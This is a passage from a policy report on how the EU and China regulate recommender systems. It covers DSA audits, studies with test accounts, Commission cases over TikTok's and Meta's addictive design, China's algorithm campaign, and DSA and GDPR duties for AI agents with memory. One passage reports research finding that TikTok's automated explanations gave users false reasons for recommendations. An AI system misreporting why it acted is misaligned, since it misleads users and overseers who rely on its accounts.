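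An archive of this kind reveals things that a Chinese filing does not. A journalist could find out that a lender had aimed a particular loan advertisement at people under 25, whereas Douyin's filing contains no example of anything Douyin has recommended. But the archive covers only advertising, so it leaves out the ordinary videos and posts that make up most of a feed. Platforms can also build a poor archive, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its archive was slow to use and left out important information, such as the content of advertisements and who had paid for them.

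The other equivalent is the public database of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence. It covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk, but the final law left them out. Systems that target job advertisements at particular people do count as high-risk, so a few recommenders may have to register.

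The relevant duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Companies will then have to provide, among other things, a "basic and concise" description of the data a system uses and how it operates. Douyin's filing would probably meet that standard.

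## Do explanations and audits show how a recommender behaves?

Explanations and audits show how a recommender behaves only to a limited extent. Platforms' explanations to users are mostly general, and researchers have found that some of TikTok's could not be true. In the EU's yearly audits, some auditors have confirmed that a control exists without measuring what it does. Researchers can also measure a recommender's behaviour from outside with simulated users, but the results are noisy and soon go out of date.

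### What platforms tell users

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. In October 2024, Instagram's and TikTok's terms only linked to explanations elsewhere, on separate "cards" for Instagram and in the Help Centre for TikTok. Reviglio and Fabbri say in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* that this may not comply with the article.

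Instagram's cards gave enough detail for users to understand how their behaviour could change what they saw. But neither platform let users adjust the parameters it described, though users could block certain words or hashtags or switch to the non-personalized feed. Someone who learned that her viewing time counted heavily could do little about it except change her viewing habits.

Douyin's tags, which Reviglio and Fabbri present as a model for the EU, both explain recommendations and let users adjust them. The app sorts a user's inferred interests into categories such as food, and then into narrower ones such as traditional snacks. The user can set her level of interest in each, which affects its weight in her recommendations. The paper describes these controls but does not test whether the feed responds to them.

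Some platforms also explain individual recommendations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the reasons TikTok gave for showing particular videos. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), Mousavi's team used automated accounts, some of which liked, shared or followed while others did not engage with videos. The team then compared TikTok's explanations with the videos' metadata and with what each account had done.

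TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, although that account had never posted a comment. The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country.

This method can show that an explanation is false, but not that it is true. If an account has liked several cooking videos and TikTok gives that as the reason for showing another, the explanation fits the account's history, but TikTok may have shown the video only because it was popular. To find out, researchers would need to check whether an otherwise matching account that had liked no cooking videos got the same video.

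It is unclear why TikTok's explanations were wrong. A neural network that ranks videos does not produce reasons in words, so separate software may pick a plausible reason from a fixed list afterwards. If so, the explanations could be wrong even when the ranking works as TikTok intends.

### How a DSA audit works

An auditor can examine more than these explanations, because the platform must give it access to documents, staff and systems. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, subject to the limits on fees and conflicts of interest in Article 37 of the DSA. In the first round, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. According to KPMG (2025), most reports had the same basic structure, with a scope, detailed test procedures and a conclusion for each DSA article.

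The Commission's rules on audits require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds, so auditors decide how much testing is enough. In the first round, they followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's main techniques. Auditors can inspect documents, settings or samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview people, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves.

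These techniques come from financial auditing, and they suit the systems that financial auditors examine. For example, a company might require two signatures for every payment above €10,000. An auditor who sees the accounting software enforce this rule in May can reasonably expect it to still do so in June, unless someone deliberately changes it.

An auditor can press a recommender's off switch, which looks like a similar control, and see the feed change. But the company keeps retraining the ranking model and testing new versions on some users, so the feed could be quite different a month later even if nobody has touched the switch. Solarova and colleagues see this as a limit of the audit method itself, which better training for auditors would not remove.

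### Four reports on the same duties

Solarova and colleagues read the four first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. They compared how the auditors tested users' control over recommendations, the ban on showing minors ads based on profiling, and the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data such as health or religion.

| Service (auditor) | Control over recommendations | Profiled ads to minors | Ads based on sensitive data |
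|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no figures | Noted that advertisers cannot select sensitive criteria |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Accepted the age that users state | Noted who was responsible for the data by contract |
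| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation | Tested whether software blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

YouTube's auditors did examine the recommendations. They concluded that a user's choices influence the main parameters, but did not report by how much. Their conclusion would hold even if changing an option replaced only one video in a hundred. A before-and-after comparison would not show that the new feed was free of profiling, since a platform could stop using some of a user's data and keep using the rest.

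Meta's auditors found the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible" on both Facebook and Instagram, in two reports with nearly identical methods and conclusions. But according to the complaint against Meta, reaching Facebook's chronological feed took four steps in February 2024, during the audit period. The Dutch judge later decided that Facebook's home screen failed this requirement. The DSA does not define "easily accessible", so an auditor and a judge can disagree in good faith. However, the judge reached different results for different screens of the same app, while Meta's audit conclusions, as the study quotes them, do not distinguish between screens.

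KPMG was more candid in its audit of TikTok. It wrote that "we could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommender, so it could not tell whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the period. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, even though the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties.

The audits therefore don't show that TikTok's controls were worse than YouTube's or Meta's. KPMG seems to have asked a harder question, whether the controls kept working for ten months, and then admitted that it couldn't answer it. An auditor that asks only whether a button exists can nearly always give an answer, usually one the client likes. There is no evidence that EY chose its tests for this reason, but letting platforms select and pay their auditors does little to discourage it. Solarova and colleagues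 mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives.

The tests on sensitive data had a different weakness. As in the hair-length example, a platform could end up showing an advertisement mainly to members of one faith just because they clicked on it more often. The checks in the table would miss this because the advertiser would have selected no sensitive criteria and used no forbidden keywords.

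### What later audits improved

Audit results looked much better in the second round. In the first, auditors gave negative opinions on 13% to 25% of platforms, depending on the duty concerning recommenders. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services, reports none in the second. On the duty to offer an option without profiling, 77% of the opinions were positive, 18% were positive with comments, and in the remaining 5% the auditors could not reach a conclusion. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in presenting them as useful, but it also lists their shortcomings.

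Some auditors found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how their recommenders weigh different parameters, which is a large part of what users are supposed to learn under Article 27. Other auditors criticized unclear information about users' options for personalization.

KPMG found that no platform's internal controls were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone when examining a recommender, so all the auditors also did at least some "substantive" testing, which means checking results directly. This partly answers the criticism of the first round, although a direct test can still be a single check on one day.

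Audit opinions sometimes improved without users getting better controls. The second-round reports came out in late November and early December 2025, about two months after the Dutch judge had ruled that Facebook and Instagram breached Article 27. Meta had not yet changed its switches, but no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on that article. The ruling was provisional, and the auditors did not have to adopt its reading of the law. Still, a regulator who relied on the audits alone would have missed a problem that users ran into every time they reopened the app.

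Platforms published their third round of reports in late 2026. This round added the EU's code of conduct on disinformation to the auditors' work, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The addition makes the audits broader but doesn't require deeper tests of recommenders. Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a public library of the reports that people can search through an AI assistant.

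### Measuring behaviour with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to also use test accounts, as researchers already do. Researchers create the accounts, have software or people use them according to a script, and record what the platform shows each one. They don't need to see the code, because they can compare accounts that differ in only one respect.

In a hypothetical audit, a researcher tests whether a video app's non-profiled feed ignores what people have watched. She creates 40 accounts with the same country, language and age. For two weeks, 20 of them watch gardening videos to the end and skip boxing, while the other 20 do the opposite. None of the accounts follows anyone, because a feed of followed accounts would differ for reasons unrelated to profiling.

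By the end of the two weeks, gardening videos make up 30% of the feed for the gardening accounts and 2% for the boxing accounts. The researcher then switches all 40 accounts to the non-profiled feed. If the app now ignores their histories, the two groups should get about the same share of gardening videos, though individual accounts will vary by chance.

Suppose the averages are 9% and 3% instead. To check whether luck could explain the gap of six percentage points, she runs a permutation test, in which a program shuffles the labels "gardening" and "boxing" among the 40 accounts thousands of times and calculates the gap each time. If only one shuffle in a hundred produces a gap that large, luck is a poor explanation, and the accounts' histories are probably still affecting the feed.

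In *Ad Personalization and Transparency in Mobile Ecosystems*, Breuer, Becker and Hollick ran a similar test on Google's and Apple's app stores in December 2024 and January 2025. They used real phones in Germany and 249 accounts. To signal an interest, such as finance, shopping or weight loss, they installed about 30 apps on an account, and they installed none on a comparison account. On Android, they waited two weeks and recorded the apps that Google Play recommended. They then turned personalization off and began recording again ten minutes later.

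Recommendations differed significantly in all 34 pairs of accounts, both before and after personalization was turned off. Turning it off significantly changed the recommendations for only four of the accounts with a signalled interest. The weight-loss accounts had marked weight loss as a sensitive topic in their Google settings, but Google Play still recommended fasting and workout apps to them. That setting covers only advertisements, so Google did not break its own policy, though users could easily expect the setting to cover recommendations too.

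This result does not establish a breach of Article 38. The paper mostly describes the setting as an opt-out from personalized advertising, so it may not be the control Google provides under Article 38. The researchers also checked that ten minutes was long enough for the ads to change, but recommendations might take longer. Breuer and colleagues sent Google their findings on advertising transparency and received only an automated reply.

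### What test accounts can get wrong

Two accounts can get very different feeds even when they behave identically. Mosnar and colleagues ran two such accounts on TikTok and compared the hashtags on their videos. They divided the number of hashtags that two videos shared by the number of different hashtags across both, so two shared out of ten would give 20%. The average similarity between the two feeds was 10%, compared with 35% in a study about three years earlier. Comparing one gardening account with one boxing account would therefore show little about how those interests affect a feed.

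Breuer and colleagues had the same problem with advertisements. They compared five pairs of accounts with identical profiles, and their statistical test found significant differences in every pair, so they concluded that the test could not detect personalized advertising. Without that check, they might have mistaken ordinary variation for personalization.

The choice of measure can change the result too. When Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds across countries by the share of hashtags in common, location seemed to make a very large difference. When they counted two videos as similar if at least one hashtag matched, feeds within the United States were 80% to 90% similar, and feeds from different countries were still about 65% similar.

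**A platform may not register what a test account does.** Mosnar and colleagues used the GDPR to request the data TikTok held on their test accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app were recorded as expected. A researcher who tested the website and concluded that likes hardly matter might therefore be wrong, because TikTok might not have registered the likes. Kaplan and colleagues built their test of the "Not Interested" button for the mobile app, which should reduce this risk.

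Platforms also ban automated accounts because they look like accounts used for spam and manipulation. TikTok banned five of the study's accounts while it was running and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Repeating the earlier work took them about nine person-months.

By then, some older findings no longer held. Earlier researchers had found that following a creator affected TikTok's recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or it may not have registered the follows in the later study. Solarova and colleagues report that some features Mousavi and colleagues used to study TikTok's explanations have since disappeared.

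Even a perfect set of test accounts would show only how the feed responds to the behaviour in their script. In the gardening example, equal averages would suggest that the feed ignores viewing history on those two topics, but the app might still use age, which was the same for all 40 accounts. The test could also miss a small effect.

Solarova and colleagues overlook this last point in their proposal for testing advertising to minors. They would compare accounts registered as minors with those registered as adults, and conclude that the platform profiles minors if the minors' accounts do not get significantly fewer personalized ads. With too few accounts, even a large difference might not be statistically significant, so a platform that does not profile minors could fail the test. It would be safer to test whether minors with different interests get different ads.

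### The auditors' side

Auditors could fairly object that Solarova and colleagues saw only part of their work. The researchers read the public versions of the audit reports, without the confidential annexes that contain detailed technical procedures, and interviewed no auditors, who are bound by confidentiality agreements. EY may have had much better evidence for its conclusions about YouTube than it published. The researchers also come from an institute that develops tests with simulated users, so they have some stake in the method they recommend.

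Auditors do fault platforms. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. The auditors were particularly critical of how platforms tell people what was decided about content they reported, with 43% of opinions on that duty negative. Simulated users would be little help in checking much of what an audit covers, such as whether the head of compliance is independent.

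The law also makes the auditors' job harder by leaving terms such as the "most significant" criteria undefined, so each firm has to develop its own test. KPMG also reports that auditors often declined to give an opinion while the Commission was investigating the same matter, which left gaps, especially in the reports on Facebook and Instagram.

Auditors and outside researchers could each make up for some of what the other lacks. An auditor could run the gardening and boxing test for a year, check in the platform's records that every action registered, and look up which data the non-profiled feed uses. It could also ask the platform not to ban its accounts, but a platform that knew which accounts were the auditor's could treat them better than everyone else's. The auditor would therefore have to keep some accounts secret and accept that a few would be banned.

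## What have regulators done about harmful personalization itself?

The European Commission has accused TikTok and Meta of designing feeds that can harm their users, but its findings are still preliminary. China acted faster. In a campaign of less than three months, the CAC and three other agencies pressed platforms to deal with repetitive feeds, unfair prices and delivery schedules, though the CAC later said that problems remained.

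Both of the Commission's cases went further than the Dutch case about Meta's off switch because they rest on the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which also protect people who never use a control. Someone who watches diet videos at two in the morning may never open the settings, so even a perfect switch may not help her.

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators, and it can impose a fine only in a final decision.

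The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. On 6 February 2026, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. When assessing risks, TikTok allegedly disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

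The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls. It based these views on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to its questions, published research, and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. The public summary does not specify how the recommender should change.

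TikTok told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every means available (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The preliminary findings against Meta followed on 10 July 2026. They were very similar to those against TikTok and relied on the same kinds of evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how formats such as reels and stories could encourage excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss even the time limits Meta had switched on for them by default.

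The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The case then moved to the stage where Meta can defend itself, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design* (2026). A separate investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram draw minors into repeated harmful content was still open in July.

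### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against the ranking of TikTok's "For You" feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission, 2026) describes an algorithm that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Such a run of similar videos is commonly called a rabbit hole. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

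Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One video about what somebody eats in a day is harmless to most people, but hundreds in a row could be bad for a teenager with an eating disorder. Removing individual videos would not solve this problem, since each one may be fine on its own.

The investigators obtained internal documents and, as Martin reports, had mental health professionals and system design specialists help them examine some 20,000 videos. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The investigators kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them. This is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether the tests accounted for the large random differences that researchers have found between identical TikTok accounts.

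Some outside evidence supports this. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that Amnesty International's researchers found a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Dittmer writes on behalf of Amnesty, which has campaigned for changes to TikTok.

TikTok already tries to interrupt such sequences. Its "dispersion" software spaces out similar videos, and users can refresh the feed or press "Not Interested". The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It found that refreshing helped only briefly and that the button stopped working after a while, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found with their automated accounts. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's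 explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be a drastic change, since Mosnar and colleagues found that viewing time affected TikTok's recommendations more than any other signal they tested. The change might also fail to help some of the people most at risk, such as a teenager with an eating disorder who likes weight-loss videos, follows the people who make them and chooses the topic from a menu.

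TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). As of mid-November, it had not formally responded.

TikTok's 2025 risk report weakens its defence. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) points out that TikTok acknowledged in the report that repeated viewing may harm people's well-being even if every video follows its rules. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, and supported the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of forbidden videos it removed cannot show whether dispersion works. TikTok also does not disclose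 in the report how much repetition it tolerates.

TikTok may have had better evidence. According to a Bloomberg story about an internal review, which Martin cites, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with everyone else could have shown how much the changes helped, but the group went without that protection. One of its members was a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

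### Final decisions so far

By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA, and none was for a feed that harms users through personalization. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists €120 million for X, €200 million for the shopping platform Temu and €550 million for its competitor AliExpress.

The AliExpress fine comes closest to a penalty for harmful personalization. The Commission fined the company for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) adds that the failures in the company's assessment were linked partly to the impact of its recommender and advertising systems. AliExpress called the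 decision disproportionate. The fine shows that the Commission will punish a poor risk assessment that involves a recommender, but proving that a feed has made someone ill is much harder than proving that a toy is unsafe.

Temu's fine also concerned illegal products. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine* that investigations into Temu's addictive design and the transparency of its recommender were still open in May.

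Companies can also end part of a case by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists two that concern recommenders. AliExpress must give shoppers, even those without an account, a user-friendly choice about personalization in each of its recommenders, and it must explain in plain language how it recommends products. The commitments last five years, an independent trustee reports on them, and any breach counts as a breach of the DSA. Although they are binding, these two commitments still concern choice and explanation.

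One earlier commitment did remove a design feature. TikTok Lite, a version of the app, gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened a case about the rewards programme's addictive effect in April 2024, and by August, less than four months later, TikTok had agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. But the programme was a new extra, whereas the "For You" feed is TikTok's main product.

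### China's campaign

On 24 November 2024 the CAC and the industry, police and market regulators announced a campaign against common problems with platforms' algorithms. It ran until 14 February 2025. Companies were to inspect themselves by the end of December, and local officials were then to check the results.

The agencies' notice turned several general duties in the Provisions into more specific demands:

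- **Repetitive feeds.** Platforms were not to push highly similar content that gets users addicted, or force people to choose interest tags. They also had to provide proper "not interested" controls.
- **Prices.** Sellers were not to charge people different prices for the same product because of their age, occupation or spending power. If a shopper failed to get a coupon, the app was not to hide the real reason behind a message such as "you're too late".
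- **Delivery work.** Platforms were not to keep cutting delivery times at the cost of more late orders, traffic violations and accidents. They had to publish the rules behind their time estimates, fees and routes, and let workers appeal.

Some companies responded quickly. The delivery platform Meituan said during the campaign that it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025, a change couriers would notice in their pay. Douyin soon opened a website explaining how its recommender works. The site gives users more information than Douyin's filing in the algorithm registry, but it doesn't by itself make anyone's feed less repetitive.

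In May 2025 the CAC said the campaign had achieved some results but problems persisted, including functions that worked poorly and low-quality recommendations. It promised stronger, long-term oversight, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025). The complaint about quality concerns content as well as repetition, since the Provisions also reflect the state's views on what people should watch. A feed could therefore be varied enough for its users and still not meet the CAC's standards.

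The CAC has continued to work through campaigns, including the one in 2026 against AI products that broke its rules.

### Two styles of enforcement

| | EU cases against TikTok and Meta | China's campaign of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two years or more from opening a case to preliminary findings | Less than 12 weeks from start to finish |
| Openness | Names the company, the suspected breach and possible changes; keeps test methods secret | Published its demands at the start; gave little public evidence about individual companies |
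| Evidence | Internal documents, research, expert interviews and, for the "For You" feed, about 20,000 videos | Companies' inspections of themselves, followed by official checks |
| Chance to contest | Access to the file, a written reply and an appeal to the EU courts after a final decision | Companies can challenge a formal penalty, but a change they make under pressure leaves little to appeal |

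The EU's final decisions will probably take much longer. Slaughter and May's *TikTok's "Addictive Design" Provisionally Found to Be a Breach of the DSA* (2026) notes that X's fine came 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, the decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027 and the one on rabbit holes in April 2028. Temu's case was faster. The Commission adopted its preliminary findings in July 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, and fined the company ten months later. Even at Temu's pace, the decision on rabbit holes would come in September 2027, and TikTok could then go to court.

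A teenager who joined TikTok at 13, when the investigation began, could be 17 before the Commission decides whether the feed was lawful. China's approach would have served her better if the platform changed its feed. But a company that inspects itself has an incentive to report success, and the CAC's assessment in May 2025 suggests that some changes were superficial.

The EU procedure gives TikTok a proper chance to show that the Commission is wrong, for example about viewing time. This also matters for users, because a mistaken order could make the feed worse without making it safer. China did better in telling all platforms in advance what they had to fix, whereas platforms in the EU learned of the Commission's specific demands only after it had accused one of them.

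### Has the Commission shown what a lawful feed looks like?

The law firm Slaughter and May argues that the line between high engagement and addiction currently seems to be wherever the European Commission draws it. The Digital Services Act neither defines nor expressly bans addictive design. It mentions the idea only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that have no legal force of their own. In a 2024 review of consumer law, the Commission acknowledged that no specific EU provision dealt with addictive design and that this left "legal uncertainty". The firm also wants the Commission to prove that addictive design features cause harm, since people who are already unhappy may scroll more.

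Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) agrees that the harm is serious but reaches a similar conclusion. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough that the company could have known what it required. Article 35(3) of the DSA lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular risks, but the Commission has not used that power for addictive design. The essay therefore reads the findings against Meta as an opening offer in a negotiation, made before any court has tested whether the Commission may demand such changes.

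Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce risks, but leave them free to choose the design. Isola judges a measure against rabbit holes by whether it reduces how often, and for how long, users get recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. TikTok could achieve this with better dispersion, a stronger "Not Interested" button or different signals. TikTok also had some warning that the ranking itself might have to change, because Article 35 lists recommender systems among the things a platform may need to adapt.

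Suppose a set of test accounts watches ten weight-loss videos each, and 40 of the next 200 videos are about weight loss. TikTok then improves its dispersion software, and the number falls to 15 with no loss of viewing time. A feed without personalization would show 4. Neither the DSA nor the Commission's press releases specify whether 15 is low enough. China's notice bans "highly similar" content but doesn't set a limit either.

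The reply therefore works well against a platform that never measured the sequences it had identified in its own risk report. Even without a model feed from the Commission, TikTok could have found out how often its software served another video on the same theme. The reply works less well if the Commission fines a company that measured the risk and reduced it, but by less than the Commission wanted. It also gives little support to a demand for one particular design, such as a feed without infinite scroll.

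Dittmer welcomes the action against TikTok but argues that without clear enough standards, regulators have to prove each breach. She wants binding design standards and would make companies prove that they meet them.

The Commission proposed one such rule in September 2026. Its KIDS Act would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. TikTok might argue that the Commission wouldn't need the new rule if the DSA already banned such feeds. The Commission could answer that the DSA allows an engagement-based feed if the platform makes it safe enough, whereas the KIDS Act would ban feeds based only on engagement for children, however well the platform managed the risk.

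## Which rules already reach AI agents with memory?

In the EU, the GDPR applies to almost any company that stores memories about its users, but the DSA's rules on recommenders don't cover most private assistants. ChatGPT is the main exception, because the European Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026. China's Provisions cover generative algorithms, though it is unclear how the off switch they require would apply to an agent. China has also regulated humanlike AI directly, and several large companies closed their custom agents around the time the new rules took effect.

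### Where a private assistant falls outside the DSA

A company's duties under the DSA depend on what kind of service it provides. Suppose an independent company runs Nora's grocery agent, which places orders through her account at a shop.

A service counts as an online platform under Article 3 of the DSA only if it makes its users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Nora's agent stores what she tells it but shows it only to her. It may still count as a hosting service, the DSA's broader category for services that store users' information, but the rules on recommenders do not apply to hosting services in general.

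The same article defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, or all those in one language, on any subject. An agent that searches only one shop's stock does not meet this definition, but one that searches the open web for recipes comes much closer.

The definition of a recommender system covers software that an online platform uses to suggest or rank information in its interface. When Nora's agent picks one yoghurt out of two hundred, it does much the same job. But the company that provides the agent is not an online platform, so it does not have to explain the agent's main parameters or offer a version without profiling.

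This changes if a marketplace builds the same agent into its own app. Article 27 then applies because an online platform is using the software to suggest products, and Article 38 also applies if the marketplace is very large. Both agents could use the same memories to choose the same yoghurt for Nora, but she would have these protections only with the marketplace's agent.

| Service | Online platform? | Search engine? | DSA duties on recommenders and design |
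|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's agent, run by an independent company | No, it shows her information only to her | No, it searches one shop | None |
| The same agent inside a marketplace | Yes | No | Articles 25 and 27, unless the company is small; Article 38 if very large |
| A chatbot that searches the web | Usually not | Probably, at least for its search function | Article 38 if very large |
| A public gallery of agents made by users | Probably, unless it is a minor part of another service | No | Articles 25 and 27, unless the company is small; Article 38 if very large |

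### What ChatGPT's designation covers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes it as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

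The decision was based on the number of people who use ChatGPT to search. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly EU users of the search feature in 2025 (Digital Watch, *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*). By the time of the designation, the figure was about 159.1 million (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), three and a half times the threshold.

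Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send people to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Two chatbots with similar abilities can therefore have different duties because of the services around them, just as Nora's two grocery agents would.

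OpenAI must now assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Articles 37 and 38 of the Digital Services Act also require it to undergo audits and offer users an option that isn't based on profiling.

However, Articles 25 and 27 apply only to online platforms, so they do not require OpenAI to make ChatGPT's unprofiled option easy to reach or forbid a manipulative design around it. The Dutch judge relied on these articles when he ordered Meta to provide a switch that stays as the user set it. A ChatGPT user whose setting kept resetting would need another legal argument, perhaps under the GDPR or consumer law.

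OpenAI might also argue that it has no "recommender system", since the definition mentions only systems that online platforms use. This argument seems weak because Article 38 expressly covers very large search engines that use recommender systems, and those words would have no effect if a search engine could never have one.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that Nora has diabetes and adds "low sugar" when she searches for a bakery. Article 38 would plausibly require an option to search without that addition. But if she asks for a dinner plan and the model answers from memory without searching the web, or if it places an order for her, the connection to search is much weaker. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision over the following months to settle many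 of the questions the designation raises.

### What the GDPR gives users

The GDPR applies to companies that process personal data, whether or not they run a platform. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. If an agent notes that Nora is "anxious about money", the note is therefore her personal data, even though she never said she was anxious.

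Nora can ask for a copy of what the company holds about her, including such inferences. If the agent has wrongly concluded from the receipt for baby formula that an infant lives with her, she can have this corrected under Article 16. A vaguer guess, such as that she is impulsive, is harder to prove wrong. She can have either inference erased only on one of the grounds listed in the GDPR.

Article 20 adds a right to data portability, which could help Nora change agents. It lets people receive, in a machine-readable format, the data they have provided and take it to another company, if the first company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Europe's data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include records of a person's behaviour, but not conclusions the company drew from them. Nora could take her €90 budget and her past orders. She might miss the agent's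 summary of her tastes most, but Article 20 gives her no right to take it.

Her diagnosis has extra protection. Article 9 forbids companies to process health data unless an exception applies, which for a consumer product is usually explicit consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2024 it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even where no prescription was necessary. A weekly basket of low-sugar food is weaker evidence about someone's health than an order for medicine, but an agent that infers diabetes from it has created health data. The company may therefore need explicit consent even if nobody asked the agent to make that inference.

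Nora's sister has the same rights over her address, but she may never learn that the agent has it. Article 14 generally requires companies to inform people whose data they got from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Nora has no such duty because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. If Nora ran the whole agent on her own computer, her sister might have no company to exercise her rights against.

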